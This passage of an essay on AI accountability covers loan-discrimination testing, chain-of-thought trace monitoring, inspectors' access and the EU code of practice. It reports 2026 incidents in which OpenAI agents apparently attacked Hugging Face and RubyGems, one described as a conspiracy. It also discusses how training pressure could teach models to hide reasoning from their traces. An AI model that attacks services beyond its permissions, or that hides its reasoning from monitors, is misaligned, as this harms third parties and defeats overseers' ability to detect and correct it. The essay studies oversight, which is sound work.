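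The safety worry remains, however. Even if only one applicant in a thousand complained, a trace that mentioned the postcode could lose the developer the case, and its lawyers would know that. The pressure to train such mentions out of traces depends on how much they could harm the developer in court, as well as on how many people read them. A court could reduce that pressure by deciding the case on the results of the postcode test and using the trace only to choose what to test. The developer would then be just as likely to lose if the model used postcodes without mentioning them, so it would gain little by penalising the mentions in training.

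Disputes are also slow. The Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025, more than five years later. Developers replace their models far more often than that. A bank that waited for a complaint to reach court would probably be unable to rerun the model, so it would need to run the main tests when it refused the application. If it stored the results with the rest of the record, an applicant who asked two years later could still get an answer.

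State AI laws in the United States require developers to report safety incidents, but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers have to keep (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*).

### What outside inspectors can read

An applicant can't test a thousand files with different postcodes or judge whether a developer's monitoring works. Inspectors could do both for her if they had enough access. So far, their access has mostly depended on agreements with developers, and the terms have varied.

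METR had unusually deep access after the Hugging Face break-in because it could read raw traces, but those traces are still text. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page one. As far as the reports show, nobody examined the main model's internals. Henry concludes that the investigators had to rely mostly on the system's own account of itself.

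This is a fair criticism of the evidence, though Henry concedes that better access might not have helped much. He cites researchers at Google DeepMind, who wrote in December 2025 that most existing interpretability techniques work poorly on large models and long chains of thought. Being able to rerun the model would probably have helped the investigators more.

Henry also quotes OpenAI's statement that its current trace monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, the failure was that nobody read the traces in time, and more disclosure to users wouldn't have fixed it.

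The UK's AI Security Institute evidently saw some of GPT-6 Astra's raw traces, because it assessed how readable they were. For its cyber evaluations, it had only summaries, many of them missing. An institute with summaries and a developer with raw traces could reach different conclusions about the same model, and both could be right. The Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists financial services among the high-stakes settings where AI agents may work, but the Institute's published tests of Astra concern matters such as cyberattacks and hidden reasoning rather than loan refusals.

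The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a standing duty to disclose. Developers who sign it file a report on each of their most capable models with the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The code asks them to include information that bears on whether their safety measures work, such as a chain of thought becoming less legible to people. They also commit to giving independent evaluators free access to any chains of thought from their most capable released models, except for models that are similarly safe to ones the developer has already assessed. In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report how well their models' chains of thought can be monitored. Constantin notes that Pachocki, who has warned against a race into unmonitorability, helped write that paper.

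These commitments apply only to developers who choose to sign the code. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that following the code doesn't bring the legal presumption of compliance that following a formal European standard would. And because the code concerns large-scale risks such as loss of control and help with weapons, a developer could report in full that its model's traces had become harder to read without saying anything about how the model treats loan applicants.

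Redwood Research has proposed a stricter arrangement in which companies would regularly publish evidence on how monitorable their models are and how this varies with architecture and training. Outside experts would review the unredacted results. Ideally, the companies would also run stress tests to see whether someone could get a model to reason without showing it in the trace. This arrangement would let outsiders check a developer's claims about its traces without reading any customer's data, and give some protection against the accidental grading that both OpenAI and Anthropic failed to notice for a time.

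In *Suspicious Minds* (November 2026), O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers shouldn't pursue new capabilities at the expense of scrutability. They list several incidents from 2026, including a May attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems that independent researchers discovered only later. They call another, the Hugging Face attack, a conspiracy, which implies that the agents knew what they were doing and agreed to do it. Most of the evidence for that came from traces, so investigators would find it much harder to tell a scheme from a malfunction if models stopped writing down their plans.

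Accountability for the refused loan depends less on such evidence. Under EU law, a rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification can be unlawful discrimination even if nobody intended it. An inspector who suspected that postcodes had this effect could run the postcode test on the bank's old applications. The inspector would need access to the model and the files, which a data protection authority can demand. The test would work even if the model no longer wrote traces.
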